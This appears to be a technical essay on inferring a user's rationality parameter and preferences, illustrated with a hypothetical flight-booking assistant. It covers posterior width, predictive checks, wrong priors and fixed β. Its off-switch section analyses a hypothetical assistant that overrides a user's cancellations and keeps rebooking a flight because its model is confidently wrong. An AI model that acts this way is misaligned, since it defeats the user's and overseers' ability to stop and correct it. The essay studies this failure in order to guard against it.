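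The repetition model won because the fitting procedure supplied the learner's actual previous choice at every step, which already reflected the rewards. A forecaster who always predicts that tomorrow's weather will be like today's has a similar advantage. When Palminteri and colleagues simulated both models with their best-fitting parameters, without supplying the learner's choices, the repetition model could not follow the swap at all. They argue that such a failure is enough to reject a model, however well it scores against its rivals. Wilson and Collins point out that the repetition model's better fit still suggests that the reward-based model is missing something too.

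Statisticians call this comparison of observed and simulated choices a predictive check. It can also locate the source of noise. Palminteri and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw sequences of 2 to 16 images and judged which of two categories the images came from. Two models each had a single noise parameter, but one placed the noise in the final choice, as softmax does, and the other placed it in the weighing of each image. In simulations, variability was the same for all sequence lengths under the first model but rose with length under the second, as it did in people. A fitted softmax β would have summarised this noise without identifying its source.

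A model can fit choices well on average and still fail to reproduce the learner's behavior when simulated. Wilson and Collins simulated one learner that had access to a cue indicating which action would be rewarded and another that did not, then fitted the cue-using model to both. The model gave higher probabilities to the choices of the learner without the cue, because that learner happened to be less noisy. But when they simulated the model with the parameters fitted to that learner, it learned the task much better than the learner had.

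These checks are becoming routine. *cpm* (2026), a software library for psychiatric research, has built-in tools for simulating fitted models and testing recovery. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (2024) recommends simulation in addition to inspecting posterior distributions. The remaining difficulty is deciding which features of the simulated choices to compare with the real ones.

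### Two users with the same posterior

Suppose two users of the travel assistant each make 100 choices between two flights, 50 for work trips and 50 for private trips. The two flights differ in utility by 1 in every choice. The assistant knows θ and fits a single β to each user.

| | Better flight on work trips | Better flight on private trips | Total | Centre of posterior for β | SD of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
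| User A | 37 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 73 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| User B | 48 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 73 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Since the totals match, so do the posteriors, and no alarm based on them can tell the two users apart.

A predictive check on the total does not help either. Suppose the designers draw values of β from the posterior and simulate 100 choices for each. The simulated users pick the better flight about 73 times on average, because the model was fitted to match that number, so both real users pass the check.

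The designers could instead compare the two kinds of trip. Under a single β, the expected rate is 73% for both, and the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

√(0.73 × 0.27 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.089

User A's rates differ by 0.02, well within one standard error, while user B's differ by 0.46, about 5 standard errors. In about 95% of simulated datasets, the two counts differ by no more than eight, and a gap as large as user B's gap of 23 occurs in fewer than one in a million.

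User B's β, fitted separately for each trip type, is about 3.2 for work trips and 0 for private ones. Perhaps her employer cares about price and duration, but on holiday she travels when her friends do. The average of 0.99 describes neither kind of trip. The first premise of the alarm argument is that a wrong model explains the choices badly. For user B, this is true only when someone sorts the choices by trip type, because the model explains them perfectly when judged by the overall rate.

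Comparing models can find the same problem if the comparison includes a suitable alternative. A model with a separate β for each type of trip beats the single-β model by 26 BIC points for user B and loses by about 5 for user A. But if the only alternative is a coin toss, the single-β model wins by 17 points for both users.

The check works only if someone thinks to look at trip type and the assistant has recorded it. The same limit applies to the earlier user who always turns down overnight flights. Neither White's test nor the mismatch index could detect that the model was wrong about her when the utility difference was constant. If the designers had split her 100 choices by whether the better flight was overnight, they would have seen that she chose it 0 out of 23 times when it was and 73 out of 77 times when it wasn't, a gap of about 9 standard errors. But they had left departure time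 out of the model because it had not occurred to them that it mattered, so they might not think to check it either.

They could try many splits instead, by weekday, season, airline and so on. With 20 independent splits and the usual 5% threshold, a user whom the model describes correctly has a 64% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. Requiring a gap of 3 standard errors brings this down to about 5%, and user B would still stand out. However, few travellers make 100 choices. After five trips of each kind, the gap between rates of 96% and 50% would be only about 1.6 standard errors, and it would take about 17 of each to reach 3. (Checking repeatedly as the choices come in creates further problems, which belong with the detection of change over time.)

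Researchers often make such comparisons when the experiment suggests what to compare. *Revealing dichotomous prior biases in social anxiety through a social prism model* (2026) simulated each participant's responses to positive and negative stimuli separately, a split the researchers had designed the experiment around. It then tested whether the simulations reproduced the observed relationship between social anxiety and the type of stimulus.

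### Whether β carries over between tasks

If β measured a stable trait, a low value could at least be a reason to think the user's choices are noisy in general, and the assistant could reuse that value when she books hotels. Psychologists have tested whether β is stable across tasks by giving the same people several of them.

Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, studied 291 people aged 8 to 30, who each did three learning tasks. Decision noise, measured as 1/β, averaged 0.33 (β of about 3) in a task where the better option switched without warning and 0.095 (β of about 10.5) in one where the correct answers stayed the same. The values differed more between tasks than between people. The switching task rewarded flexibility, so some of its apparent noise was probably useful exploration. *Humans adapt rationally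 to approximate estimates of uncertainty* found lower estimates of β when the wins or losses in a task were noisier.

People's positions relative to each other were somewhat more stable. Noise in the task with fixed answers predicted noise in each of the other two, though those two did not predict each other. To see how much of the inconsistency came from imprecise estimates, Eckstein and colleagues simulated agents that used the same parameters in every task and fitted them in the same way. For most parameters and pairs of tasks, agreement between tasks was significantly weaker in people than in these agents, so estimation error could not account for all of the inconsistency.

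Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave five tasks to 548 people. Recovery was excellent for most parameters, and estimates from 115 people who repeated the tasks two weeks later were reasonably stable. But parameters with similar names were mostly unrelated across tasks. Inverse temperatures were the most strongly related, yet their highest correlation between any two tasks was only 0.23 in size, or about 0.35 when the researchers fitted both tasks together to allow for measurement error. A statistical model that grouped parameters by task fitted better than one that grouped them by what they were supposed to measure, although neither fitted well.

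These results are a reason to interpret successful recovery cautiously. A parameter can be precise, recoverable and fairly stable over two weeks while mostly describing how a person handles one particular task. The travel assistant's β for domestic flights may be just as task-specific.

### Narrow posteriors in behavioural game theory

Behavioural game theorists model how people choose when the outcome also depends on other people's choices. Unusually, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2012) examined whole posteriors for such models, instead of single best estimates, in *Behavioral Game Theoretic Models*. They combined 400 observations from each of nine studies, 3,600 in all.

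Their first model assumes that people reason a limited number of steps ahead. Some choose at random, others respond to the random choosers, others respond to a mixture of those two groups, and so on. A single parameter gives the average number of steps, and earlier researchers had recommended setting it to 1.5. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that more than 99% of the posterior lay between 0.51 and 0.59. In an earlier comparison, they had found that this model predicted behaviour less well than its best rival, so the posterior was very narrow even though the model was poor.

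The pooled posterior was also narrower than the posterior from any single study, though the studies did not obviously agree with one another. One from 1994 had a median of 1.43 and a wide posterior with several peaks. Small samples may explain some of the differences, but the pooled posterior would be narrow either way, as it was for user B.

The second model predicted best in the earlier comparison. It has three types of player and gives two of them a precision, which is the same thing as β. The posterior estimate of precision was about 3.1 for the simpler reasoners and about 0.18 for the more sophisticated ones, so the sophisticated players were apparently 17 times less sensitive to what they stood to gain. They also seemed to believe that the simpler reasoners had a precision between 0.023 and 0.034, about a hundredth of the estimated value.

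Wright and Leyton-Brown considered two explanations. Reasoning about other people might be demanding enough to cause mistakes, or the parameters might have taken strange values to compensate for something the model left out. They tested the second explanation by building variations of the model. One used a single precision for everyone and let players respond to a mixture of all the simpler types. It had four parameters instead of five, but it assigned new data about twice the probability that the original did, and its precision was an unremarkable 0.20.

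They began this search because the posterior's location made no sense as a description of people. Its width did not indicate a problem, since the two most puzzling estimates were also tightly concentrated. Its shape may have been informative, because the original model's posteriors were jagged with several peaks and the new model's were smooth. But recognising a strange location requires some idea of what a sensible value would be. The travel assistant's designers would have noticed a posterior in which the user preferred to pay more, but a β of 0.99 would not have surprised anyone.

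### An assistant that infers a user's memory

An assistant can model the reason for a user's mistakes instead of treating them all as noise. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, do this for people who forget. A simulated user has to look at an object in one room of a small maze, remember it, and walk to the exit with the matching object. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability θ (here the rate of forgetting, not preference weights). The user acts sensibly on whatever she still remembers. With θ at 0.4 she lingers to get a better look, and at 0.7 she sometimes goes back to check.

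The assistant watches the user's movements and keeps a posterior over θ and the current contents of her memory. After 100 steps, the posterior mean was off by an average of 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and by 95% after 78. In one example, the posterior wavered between 0.4 and 0.6 before converging on the true value of 0.4. Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant to use these beliefs. It didn't intervene when users had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go.

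All the test users were simulated from the assistant's own model, with no human participants. The true θ was always one of the 11 values from 0 to 1 that the assistant considered possible. The assistant also knew the layout of the maze and the rule by which memories disappear. Wilson and Collins would call this a parameter recovery study. It shows that the method can distinguish different degrees of forgetting when forgetting is the real cause. Zhu and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and concede that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

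A user might remember the object but go back to the room out of caution, which the assistant's model leaves out. The assistant can attribute her return only to forgetting or chance, so it would probably infer that she has a poor memory and offer reminders she does not need. If she kept going back, its posterior could narrow around the wrong explanation. A predictive check might expose the mistake, because a cautious user should reach the right exit more reliably than simulated users with the inferred rate of forgetting. But the designers would have to think to compare success rates as well as routes.

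## When the prior is wrong or the rationality level is fixed in advance

An assistant that mistakes its user's caution for forgetfulness has the wrong model of how the user behaves. An assistant can also have the right model but start out nearly certain of the wrong parameter value. Observing enough of the user's choices will usually correct this second error, but until then the width of the posterior gives little sign of it.

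### A confident prior and contrary data

Suppose the designers tested the travel assistant on colleagues who compared flights very carefully, and therefore gave β a normal prior with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The new user is less careful, with a true β of 1. The flights in every pair differ in utility by 1, and she picks the one with higher utility in 73 of 100 pairs. Without the prior, these choices give an estimate for β of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.225.

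If the likelihood is normal too, so is the posterior. Writing precision for 1 ÷ variance,

posterior precision = prior precision + data precision

posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + data precision × data estimate) ÷ posterior precision

The two precisions are 4 and 19.8, so the posterior has a mean of about 1.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.2.

The prior mean and the data estimate are 4 apart. If the prior were right, that gap would have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.225²) = 0.55, so they disagree by about 7 standard deviations. But the posterior's width doesn't reflect this disagreement, because the formula for the precision contains neither the prior mean nor the data estimate. An estimate of 5, equal to the prior mean, would have given the same width. The posterior mean also fits neither well, since it lies 3 standard errors above the data estimate and more than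 6 prior standard deviations below the prior mean.

The Boltzmann rule does not produce an exactly normal likelihood, so the width of the exact posterior does depend on the conflict between the prior and the user's choices. However, the conflict makes the posterior narrower. The exact posterior has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If the user had been as careful as the designers expected and had picked the higher-rated flight 99 times, the posterior would have centred near 4.9 with a standard deviation of 0.46. The posterior is about half as wide when the prior is wrong because choices carry much less information about β when β is large.

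More choices do solve this problem. The table follows the same user, with the exact likelihood.

| Choices | Higher-rated flight picked | Peak of posterior | SD of β | Distance from the true β, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4.28 | 0.49 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 73 | 1.80 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 731 | 1.08 | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 7,311 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The logarithm of the posterior is the logarithm of the prior plus one term for every choice. The prior's term stays the same size as the others accumulate, so its effect on the estimate after n choices shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the posterior narrows. More choices therefore correct a wrong prior, as long as it has full support, meaning that it gives some probability to every region of possible values. They don't correct a wrong likelihood, because each choice adds another term with the same error. For the user who refuses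 overnight flights, the estimate would stay near 1 however many choices she made.

For a traveller who books ten flights a year, though, the prior matters for a long time. After ten choices, the standard deviation has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.49, and the assistant still expects her to make almost no mistakes.

### Heavy tails, hard edges and coarse grids

The normal prior influences the posterior so strongly because its tails are thin and a β of 1 is 8 standard deviations from its mean. A Student's t prior with one degree of freedom, centred at 5 with a scale of 0.5, has much heavier tails. With this prior, the posterior after the same 100 choices peaks at about 1.02, so the prior has almost no influence.

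After only a few choices, a heavy-tailed prior can produce a posterior with two peaks. Suppose the designers put 90% of the probability on their original normal prior and spread the other 10% evenly from 0 to 10, in case they were wrong about the user. The standard deviation of this mixture is about 1.0. The user then picks the lower-rated flight once in her first four choices, which a user with β near 5 would rarely do. The posterior has one peak near 4.75 and another near 1.1, and its standard deviation has risen to 1.6. After 100 choices, only the lower peak remains, and the standard deviation has fallen to 0.23.

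In this example, a conflict between prior and data widens the posterior, as the alarm argument requires. But the widening is brief, and it happens only because the designers assigned some probability to being wrong.

Priors that exclude the true value have the opposite effect, as the earlier example with an upper limit of 2 showed. If the designers spread the prior evenly between 3 and 7, her 73 picks would concentrate the posterior just above 3, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. If she had picked the higher-rated flight just 50 times, which is even harder to reconcile with the prior, the standard deviation would be 0.02.

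A coarse grid of candidate values excludes the true value less obviously. Suppose the assistant considers only β = 0, 2 and 4, and the user picks the higher-rated flight in 292 of 400 pairs. Her true β is 1, halfway between two candidates, yet the posterior puts 99.997% probability on β = 2 and has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The pile-up at the edge and this collapse onto one grid point are both cases of misspecification in the strict sense, because no available value describes her, and more choices only make them worse.

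### Checking the prior against the data

Prior-data conflict occurs when the data fall where the prior put almost no probability. In 1980, the statistician George Box proposed checking for it with the prior predictive distribution, the distribution of data that the model predicts before it is updated on any. To approximate this distribution, the designers draw a β from the prior, simulate 100 choices with it, count how often the simulated user picks the higher-rated flight, and repeat.

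With the prior centred at 5, the simulated users pick the higher-rated flight about 99 times on average and almost always at least 96 times. The probability that they pick it 73 or fewer times is less than one in a trillion. They pick the lower-rated flight three or more times in the first ten choices in only about one of every 10,000 runs, so the designers could have used this check to find the problem after ten choices, when the posterior was still centred above 4.

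A check based on the posterior is weaker here, but not useless. The exact posterior after 100 choices predicts about 86 picks, give or take 4.6, and she made 73. In the previous section, the posterior fitted to users A and B matched their totals almost perfectly because no strong prior shifted it away from those totals.

An alarming result from Box's check could come from a wrong prior or a wrong likelihood. In 2006, Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov proposed checking the two separately. Their method splits the data into a sufficient statistic, which is a summary containing all the data's information about the parameter, and a remainder. It first uses the remainder to check the likelihood, then compares the prior with the sufficient statistic alone. When all pairs have the same utility difference, the sufficient statistic for β is the number of times the user picked the higher-rated flight.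 The remainder is the record of which pairs she picked it in, and it showed that user B chose carefully for work trips and randomly for private ones.

Suppose the designers had given the user who refuses overnight flights a prior centred at 3, which correctly describes her choices among daytime flights. The prior would predict about 95 picks, but she made 73. The shortfall would look like the result of a bad prior, and designers who widened the prior would get a posterior centred near 1 and consider the problem solved. They could find the real cause, her refusal of overnight flights, if they first thought to check how her picks varied with departure time.

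The check becomes less sensitive as the prior gets wider. If the prior's standard deviation were 2 instead of 0.5, the same data would be only about 2 standard deviations from the prior mean. This is mostly harmless because a prior that wide would barely shift the estimate.

### What a fixed β does to the weights

Many systems use a fixed β instead of learning it. Setting β to 1, for example, amounts to using a prior with zero width. The posterior for β then has zero width too, whatever the user does, so a warning based on that width can never be triggered.

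A fixed β is harmless if the size of the weights is free and the prior over them is flat, because the size then adjusts to compensate for any error in β. But if the designers have also fixed the size of the weights, or allowed only a list of candidates, a wrong β changes how strongly each choice counts as evidence.

Take the assistant that considers only a price-minded user and a time-minded one. Every pair contains a cheap flight and a fast one, and each user rates her preferred kind higher by 1. Starting from even odds,

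odds in favour of time-minded = exp(assumed β × (fast choices − cheap choices))

The assumed β works like an exchange rate between choices and confidence. Suppose the real user is price-minded with β = 0.5, so she takes the cheap flight 62% of the time. About 28% of such users would take the fast flight at least three times in their first five choices. If this one takes it exactly three times, the assistant reaches these conclusions:

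| Assumed β | Probability that she is time-minded |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.993 |

The same five choices can leave the assistant almost undecided or almost certain, depending on the value it assumes for β. It favours the wrong hypothesis in every row, because β affects only how strongly it favours it. Overestimating β does no extra harm if the assistant must book a flight now, but it does when the assistant has to decide whether to ask the user or how to combine these choices with other evidence.

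Ghosal and colleagues argue more generally that a robot becomes more confident about the reward function (θ here) as its assumed β rises. At β = 0, a choice leaves a uniform belief unchanged. As β approaches infinity, the choice rules out every reward function under which another option was better. They also show that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of her true reward function falls exponentially with the assumed β. If a user picks a flight that is worse by 1, that likelihood is 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5.

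The proof about confidence covers the two extremes of β, and the values between them do not always follow the pattern. If every candidate reward function agrees that the chosen flight was better, the belief is uniform at both extremes and narrower in between. Ghosal and colleagues also present a proposition that, for a person who never makes mistakes, the true reward function has the highest likelihood at any assumed β. This isn't generally true, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. If a user with weights of 0.6 on cheapness and 0.8 on speed picks the cheaper of two equally long flights, weights of 1 and 0 make her choice more probable than her own weights do. Ghosal and colleagues use these arguments to advise guessing low if β is unknown, but given these exceptions, the advice depends more on their simulations than on the proofs.

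### How much a wrong β costs

In the main simulations of Ghosal and colleagues, a robot learned how much a simulated person valued four colours of tile on a 10-by-10 grid. It considered 1,000 possible reward functions, whose weight vectors all had the same length so that scaling the weights could not compensate for an error in β. One version of the robot assumed β = 1. Another estimated β from a calibration phase, in which the person gave 20 pieces of feedback on reward functions the robot already knew. Each version then received five pieces of feedback on an unknown reward function and planned a path using its posterior mean.

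A regret of 0 means the robot chose the best possible path, and 1 means it did no better than moving at random. The default of β = 1 did clearly worse than the fitted value when the person was much noisier than β = 1, but regret was about the same when the person was more consistent. However, the inferred weights were less accurate when the robot underestimated β. Underestimating β is therefore safer than overestimating it for a robot that only has to pick a good path, but less so for anyone who wants to use the robot's estimates to describe the person.

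Another simulated person was both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moments of an experience. The robot's average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 when it was given the exact biases. Fitting β made little difference for people who were too optimistic about where their moves would take them, and regret grew with the bias.

In one study, seven participants steered a marker that kept sliding if they did not press a key in time, and also compared finished paths without time pressure. Fitting the rationality level β improved inference from the steering (p = 0.02) but not significantly from the comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The benefit was largest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to use (p = 0.0001). A robot that overestimates how well people steer asks them to steer more often, even though comparisons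 are more informative when β is low. A wrong β therefore affects both what a system asks and what it infers from the answers.

Jeon and colleagues studied a more specialised rationality parameter, β₀, which describes how well people choose between kinds of feedback, separately from how well they give it. If a person can either correct a robot or switch it off, for example, her choice is itself evidence about what she wants. They simulated people with a fixed β₀ and robots that assumed β₀ values from 0 to 10, and averaged the results over 50 random reward functions.

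The robots did badly when they treated the person's choice between correcting and switching off as informative but her true β₀ was 0, which meant the choice carried no information. For true values of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, the robots' beliefs stayed close to correct over a wide range of assumptions. This again suggests that assuming too much rationality is the more dangerous mistake, although the result concerns β₀ and may not carry over to β. Assuming the correct β₀ also did not always give the lowest regret. Regret was averaged over the whole posterior, so a sharper posterior could score better even if it was overconfident.

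*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) provides the strongest evidence that a fixed rationality model can make a posterior confidently wrong. The researchers generated 20 small random environments, each with 10 states and two actions, and 64 possible reward functions. Simulated people with various biases acted in these environments for up to 30 steps. The researchers scored each posterior by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function.

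If the robot models the person correctly, its average log loss equals the average entropy of its posterior, so its uncertainty accurately predicts its average loss. If the model is wrong, loss and entropy can differ. When the robot treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, inference could be so poor that the robot would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. A robot that starts with 64 equally probable reward functions and keeps that prior has a log loss of log 64, or 4.16. Its loss can exceed 4.16 only if it moves probability away from the true reward function, so a wide posterior cannot explain the result.

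Chan and colleagues describe a person who walks to a small nearby reward because she does not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A Boltzmann robot infers that the small reward must be worth nearly as much to her as the large one. An assistant would misread a traveller who books the first acceptable flight without scrolling down in the same way.

Part of the damage probably comes from the high fixed β, so it doesn't show that the Boltzmann model is hopeless for biased people. With β set to 10, the robot assumes mistakes are rare and interprets most of them as preferences. Ghosal and colleagues used similar biases and found that raising the assumed β from 1 to 5 made inference from short-sighted people worse, while lowering it to 0.5 brought the default closer to the fitted version. A lower β would make the robot less sure of the wrong explanation, though the robot still wouldn't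 learn that the person is short-sighted.

Chan and colleagues also found that a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. With a correct model, biased people could even be more informative than perfectly rational ones, so treating irrationality as noise can throw away useful evidence. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them. The log loss was 1.383, almost exactly log 4, which is the loss of a robot that has learned nothing. For drivers who planned three steps ahead, it was 0.690.

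### Letting β vary

Several recent papers replace the fixed value with one that depends on the person or the situation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives every comparison between two chatbot answers its own β. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the preference, and

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (threshold − estimated probability of bias)))

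where k sets how quickly β falls around the threshold. A travel assistant could do the same with choices made under a banner announcing that only two seats remain.

In the main experiment, three quarters of the simulated labels preferred the biased answer. Chatbots trained with the variable β gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. Chatbots trained with a fixed β gave it only about 1.7% of the time, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. This is consistent with the table of assumed β values, since a fixed β changes the strength of every label by the same factor and so cannot reverse a majority.

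The improvement depends on information from outside the preferences. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types where it was close to guessing. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to correct cases in which the judge had the direction backwards.

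Estimating how careful each person is has a similar requirement. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider chatbot users who choose between answers from a stronger model and a weaker one. Some read both answers and others click at random. If an attentive user would prefer the stronger model at rate μ, a user with attentiveness η does so with probability

½ + η × (μ − ½)

A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a mostly inattentive one with η = 0.2 and μ = 1 both choose the stronger model 60% of the time, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Cai and Li resolve this with prior knowledge, such as an upper limit on μ or a value of μ estimated from a few dozen expert judgements.

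If the designers fix μ at the wrong value, the estimate of η will be wrong too. Suppose the true values are μ = 0.6 and η = 1, but the designers fix μ at 1. After 5,000 choices, the estimate of η would be about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.014. The posterior would be tightly concentrated around a value that describes a careless user, even though the user is attentive.

In the paper's experiments, 400 simulated users each labelled 50 pairs of answers. Dropping the 20% of users with the lowest estimated attentiveness raised the trained chatbot's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points in the main tests. When the same model wrote both answers, μ was 0.5, attentive users were indistinguishable from casual ones, and filtering did not help. The simulated users all shared one standard of quality. A real user who reads carefully but has unusual tastes could look inattentive,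 and the filter would then discard the feedback that could help the system learn about her.

### Uncertainty and the off switch

The width of a posterior also matters to a well-known argument about keeping machines under human control, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented as the off-switch game. In the game, a robot's only goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, do nothing or defer to her. If it defers, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

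For the travel assistant, acting at once means booking a flight, and deferring means asking for approval. Write U for how much better the booking is for the user than no booking. If she approves exactly the bookings that are good for her, then

value of booking now = average of U

value of asking = average of the larger of U and 0

The second average is never lower than the first, and is higher whenever U might be negative. An uncertain assistant therefore has a reason to let her stop it, while one that is sure the booking is good expects to gain nothing by asking.

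Real users make mistakes, which changes the result. Suppose the booking is worth either +1 or −3 to the user, and she approves it with the probability given by the Boltzmann rule.

| Assistant's probability that U is +1 | Book now | Ask a perfect user | Ask a user with β = 1 | Ask a user with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

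An assistant that is 80% sure a booking is good asks a user with β = 1 before making it, but one that is 99% sure books without asking, because it expects her to veto more good bookings than bad ones.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, proved a version of this for a robot that learns a person's utilities from her earlier choices. If she is perfectly rational, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives. If she sometimes errs, a robot that is certain about her utilities never finds it best to defer, so uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient. If communication carries a penalty, a robot that is certain about her utilities does not defer even if she is perfectly rational. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred,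 while robots that calculated or approximated the posterior in three different ways made similar decisions and sometimes deferred. They conclude that a system that helps people should represent its uncertainty, even if only roughly.

This is a good argument against discarding the posterior. But it assumes that the robot's uncertainty is about the right things. In Benavoli and colleagues' game, the person's utilities come from the prior that the robot uses, which they acknowledge is unlikely in practice.

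Ryan Carey raised this objection to the off-switch argument in 2018. A robot that learns preferences has a reason to obey a shutdown command if, according to its own model, the command is evidence about what is valuable. An error in the prior or in the set of reward functions the robot considers can remove that reason. Carey constructed scenarios in which such errors led the robot to ignore the command.

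The flight example shows how this could happen. The assistant is 99% sure that an overnight flight is worth +1 to the user, because the flight is cheap and her past choices left it with a narrow posterior. She cancels the booking. A user with β = 1 would cancel a good booking with probability 0.27 and a bad one with probability 0.95, so the assistant's confidence falls only to 97%, and it books the flight again. If each cancellation counts as independent evidence, it stops rebooking after the third. If its model gives zero probability to a loss, perhaps because the model omits departure time as a motive and nothing else is wrong with the flight, no number of cancellations will change its mind.

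A low β makes the problem worse, as the last column of the table shows. The assistant that is only 80% sure would ask a user with β = 1 but not one with β = 0.1. For the quadcopter that flew around people, a low β was a reason for caution, because the designers treated it as a sign that the model fitted badly. In the off-switch game, β describes how reliable the person is, so a low value is a reason to overrule her. But a motive missing from the model can also lower β, and the assistant could then dismiss her objections as mistakes when they are the best evidence that its model is wrong.

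Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, identify another way a sensible person can look irrational. Someone who must choose between two options she cannot rank may choose differently on different days. An assistant that assumes she can always rank them will interpret the variation as noise. The paper proposes letting people answer that two options are incomparable.

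Defenders of the off-switch argument can reply that these failures show a need for better priors and richer models, not a problem with uncertainty itself. Heavier tails, a lower assumed β and some probability for unlisted motives would all make the assistant more willing to accept a veto. The reply has some merit, since the assistant that assigned even a 1% chance to a loss did eventually stop. But the off switch then depends on whether the designers anticipated how their model might be wrong, and a person most needs the switch when the model is wrong. Carey argued for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified component. For the travel assistant, that component could be a rule outside the user model that a cancelled flight stays cancelled.

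## Unfamiliar choices and uncertainty about predictions

In the off-switch game, the assistant decided whether to ask based on how unsure it was about one booking. That uncertainty depends on the flight as well as the posterior. An assistant can know precisely how much a user minds paying an extra €100 and still have little idea how much she would pay for a faster flight. So the spread of its prediction for a particular flight might be a sign that the option is unfamiliar, even if the posterior's width is a poor sign that the model is wrong.

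### Predicting one new flight

Ratings make this easier to calculate than choices. Suppose the user gives each flight a score, and the assistant assumes that

rating = θ₁ × cheapness + θ₂ × speed + noise

It measures cheapness in hundreds of euros and speed in hours, both relative to her usual flight. The noise has a variance of 1, and each weight has a standard normal prior. She rates 100 flights that all take the usual time. Half are €100 cheaper than usual, and half are €100 more expensive.

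These ratings carry no information about θ₂, which keeps its prior standard deviation of 1. The precision of θ₁ rises from 1 to 101, so its standard deviation falls to 0.10. For any new flight,

variance of predicted utility = cheapness² ÷ 101 + speed²

| New flight | SD of predicted utility |
|---|---|
| €100 cheaper, usual duration | 0.10 |
| Usual price, an hour faster | 1.00 |
| €900 dearer, usual duration | 0.90 |
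| €100 cheaper, usual duration, overnight | 0.10 |

In the second row, the flight differs from everything she has rated, and the prediction is ten times as uncertain as in the first row. A wide prediction can therefore be a useful warning of covariate shift. The posterior for θ alone cannot provide this warning, because it is the same whichever flight comes up. But the extra width comes from missing data, so a correct model would produce it too.

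The third row is less reassuring than it looks, because the uncertainty about the €900 flight can shrink without ratings of similar flights. If the user rated 10,000 flights within €100 of her usual price, the standard deviation for the €900 flight would fall to 0.09. In the model, every extra €100 matters equally, so ratings of small price differences count as evidence about large ones. If each extra €100 matters less to her at higher prices, the prediction will be wrong despite its small standard deviation.

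In the last row, the model has no feature for departure time, so it can't distinguish an overnight flight from a daytime one. If the user dislikes overnight flights enough to lower her rating by 2, the prediction is off by about 20 standard deviations, but the calculated uncertainty stays the same.

An alarm also has to separate uncertainty about utility from noise in the answers. With the noise included, the standard deviation of the predicted rating is 1.00 in the first row and 1.41 in the second, so the tenfold difference shrinks to a factor of about 1.4. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data could remove it and aleatoric otherwise.

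The same problem arises when she chooses between two flights. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the assistant predicts a 50% chance of each choice if the flights are identical, and also if one is an hour faster and the assistant has no information about θ₂. Mutual information distinguishes the cases by measuring how much the assistant would learn about the weights from her choice. It is 0 for the identical flights and about 0.09 for the other pair, compared with 0.69 for a choice that settled a fifty-fifty question.

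### The same flights with the opposite answers

Suppose that the user's true θ₁ was 1 during those first 100 ratings, and that the noise averaged out. The assistant's estimate is 0.99, slightly below 1 because of the prior. Her preference then reverses, perhaps because a new employer pays for her flights and she starts to associate cheap tickets with bad service. She rates another 100 flights with the same prices as before, but with θ₁ = −1.

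The two batches cancel, so the estimate falls to 0. Its standard deviation also falls, from 0.10 to 0.07, because the precision is now 201. The assistant has become more certain of a weight that was wrong both before and after the change. The standard deviation depends on which flights she rated and not on her answers, so her answers could not have increased it.

Choices under the Boltzmann rule give a similar result. Suppose the two flights in every pair differ in price by €100, and she picks the cheaper one in 73 of the first 100 pairs and 27 of the next 100. The standard deviation falls from about 0.22 to 0.14. Here her choices do affect the standard deviation, but only by moving the estimate to a value where each choice is more informative.

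The width can respond to surprising ratings if the assistant also learns the size of the noise. After the reversal, its noise variance would rise from about 1 to 2, and the standard deviation of θ₁ would be about 0.10, the same as before the change. So learning the noise cancels the false gain in precision but still produces no alarm. The doubled noise estimate would be a better sign of trouble, much like a low β. (Monitoring for preference change needs tests that look at the order of the answers, which this calculation ignores.)

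### Bayesian neural networks

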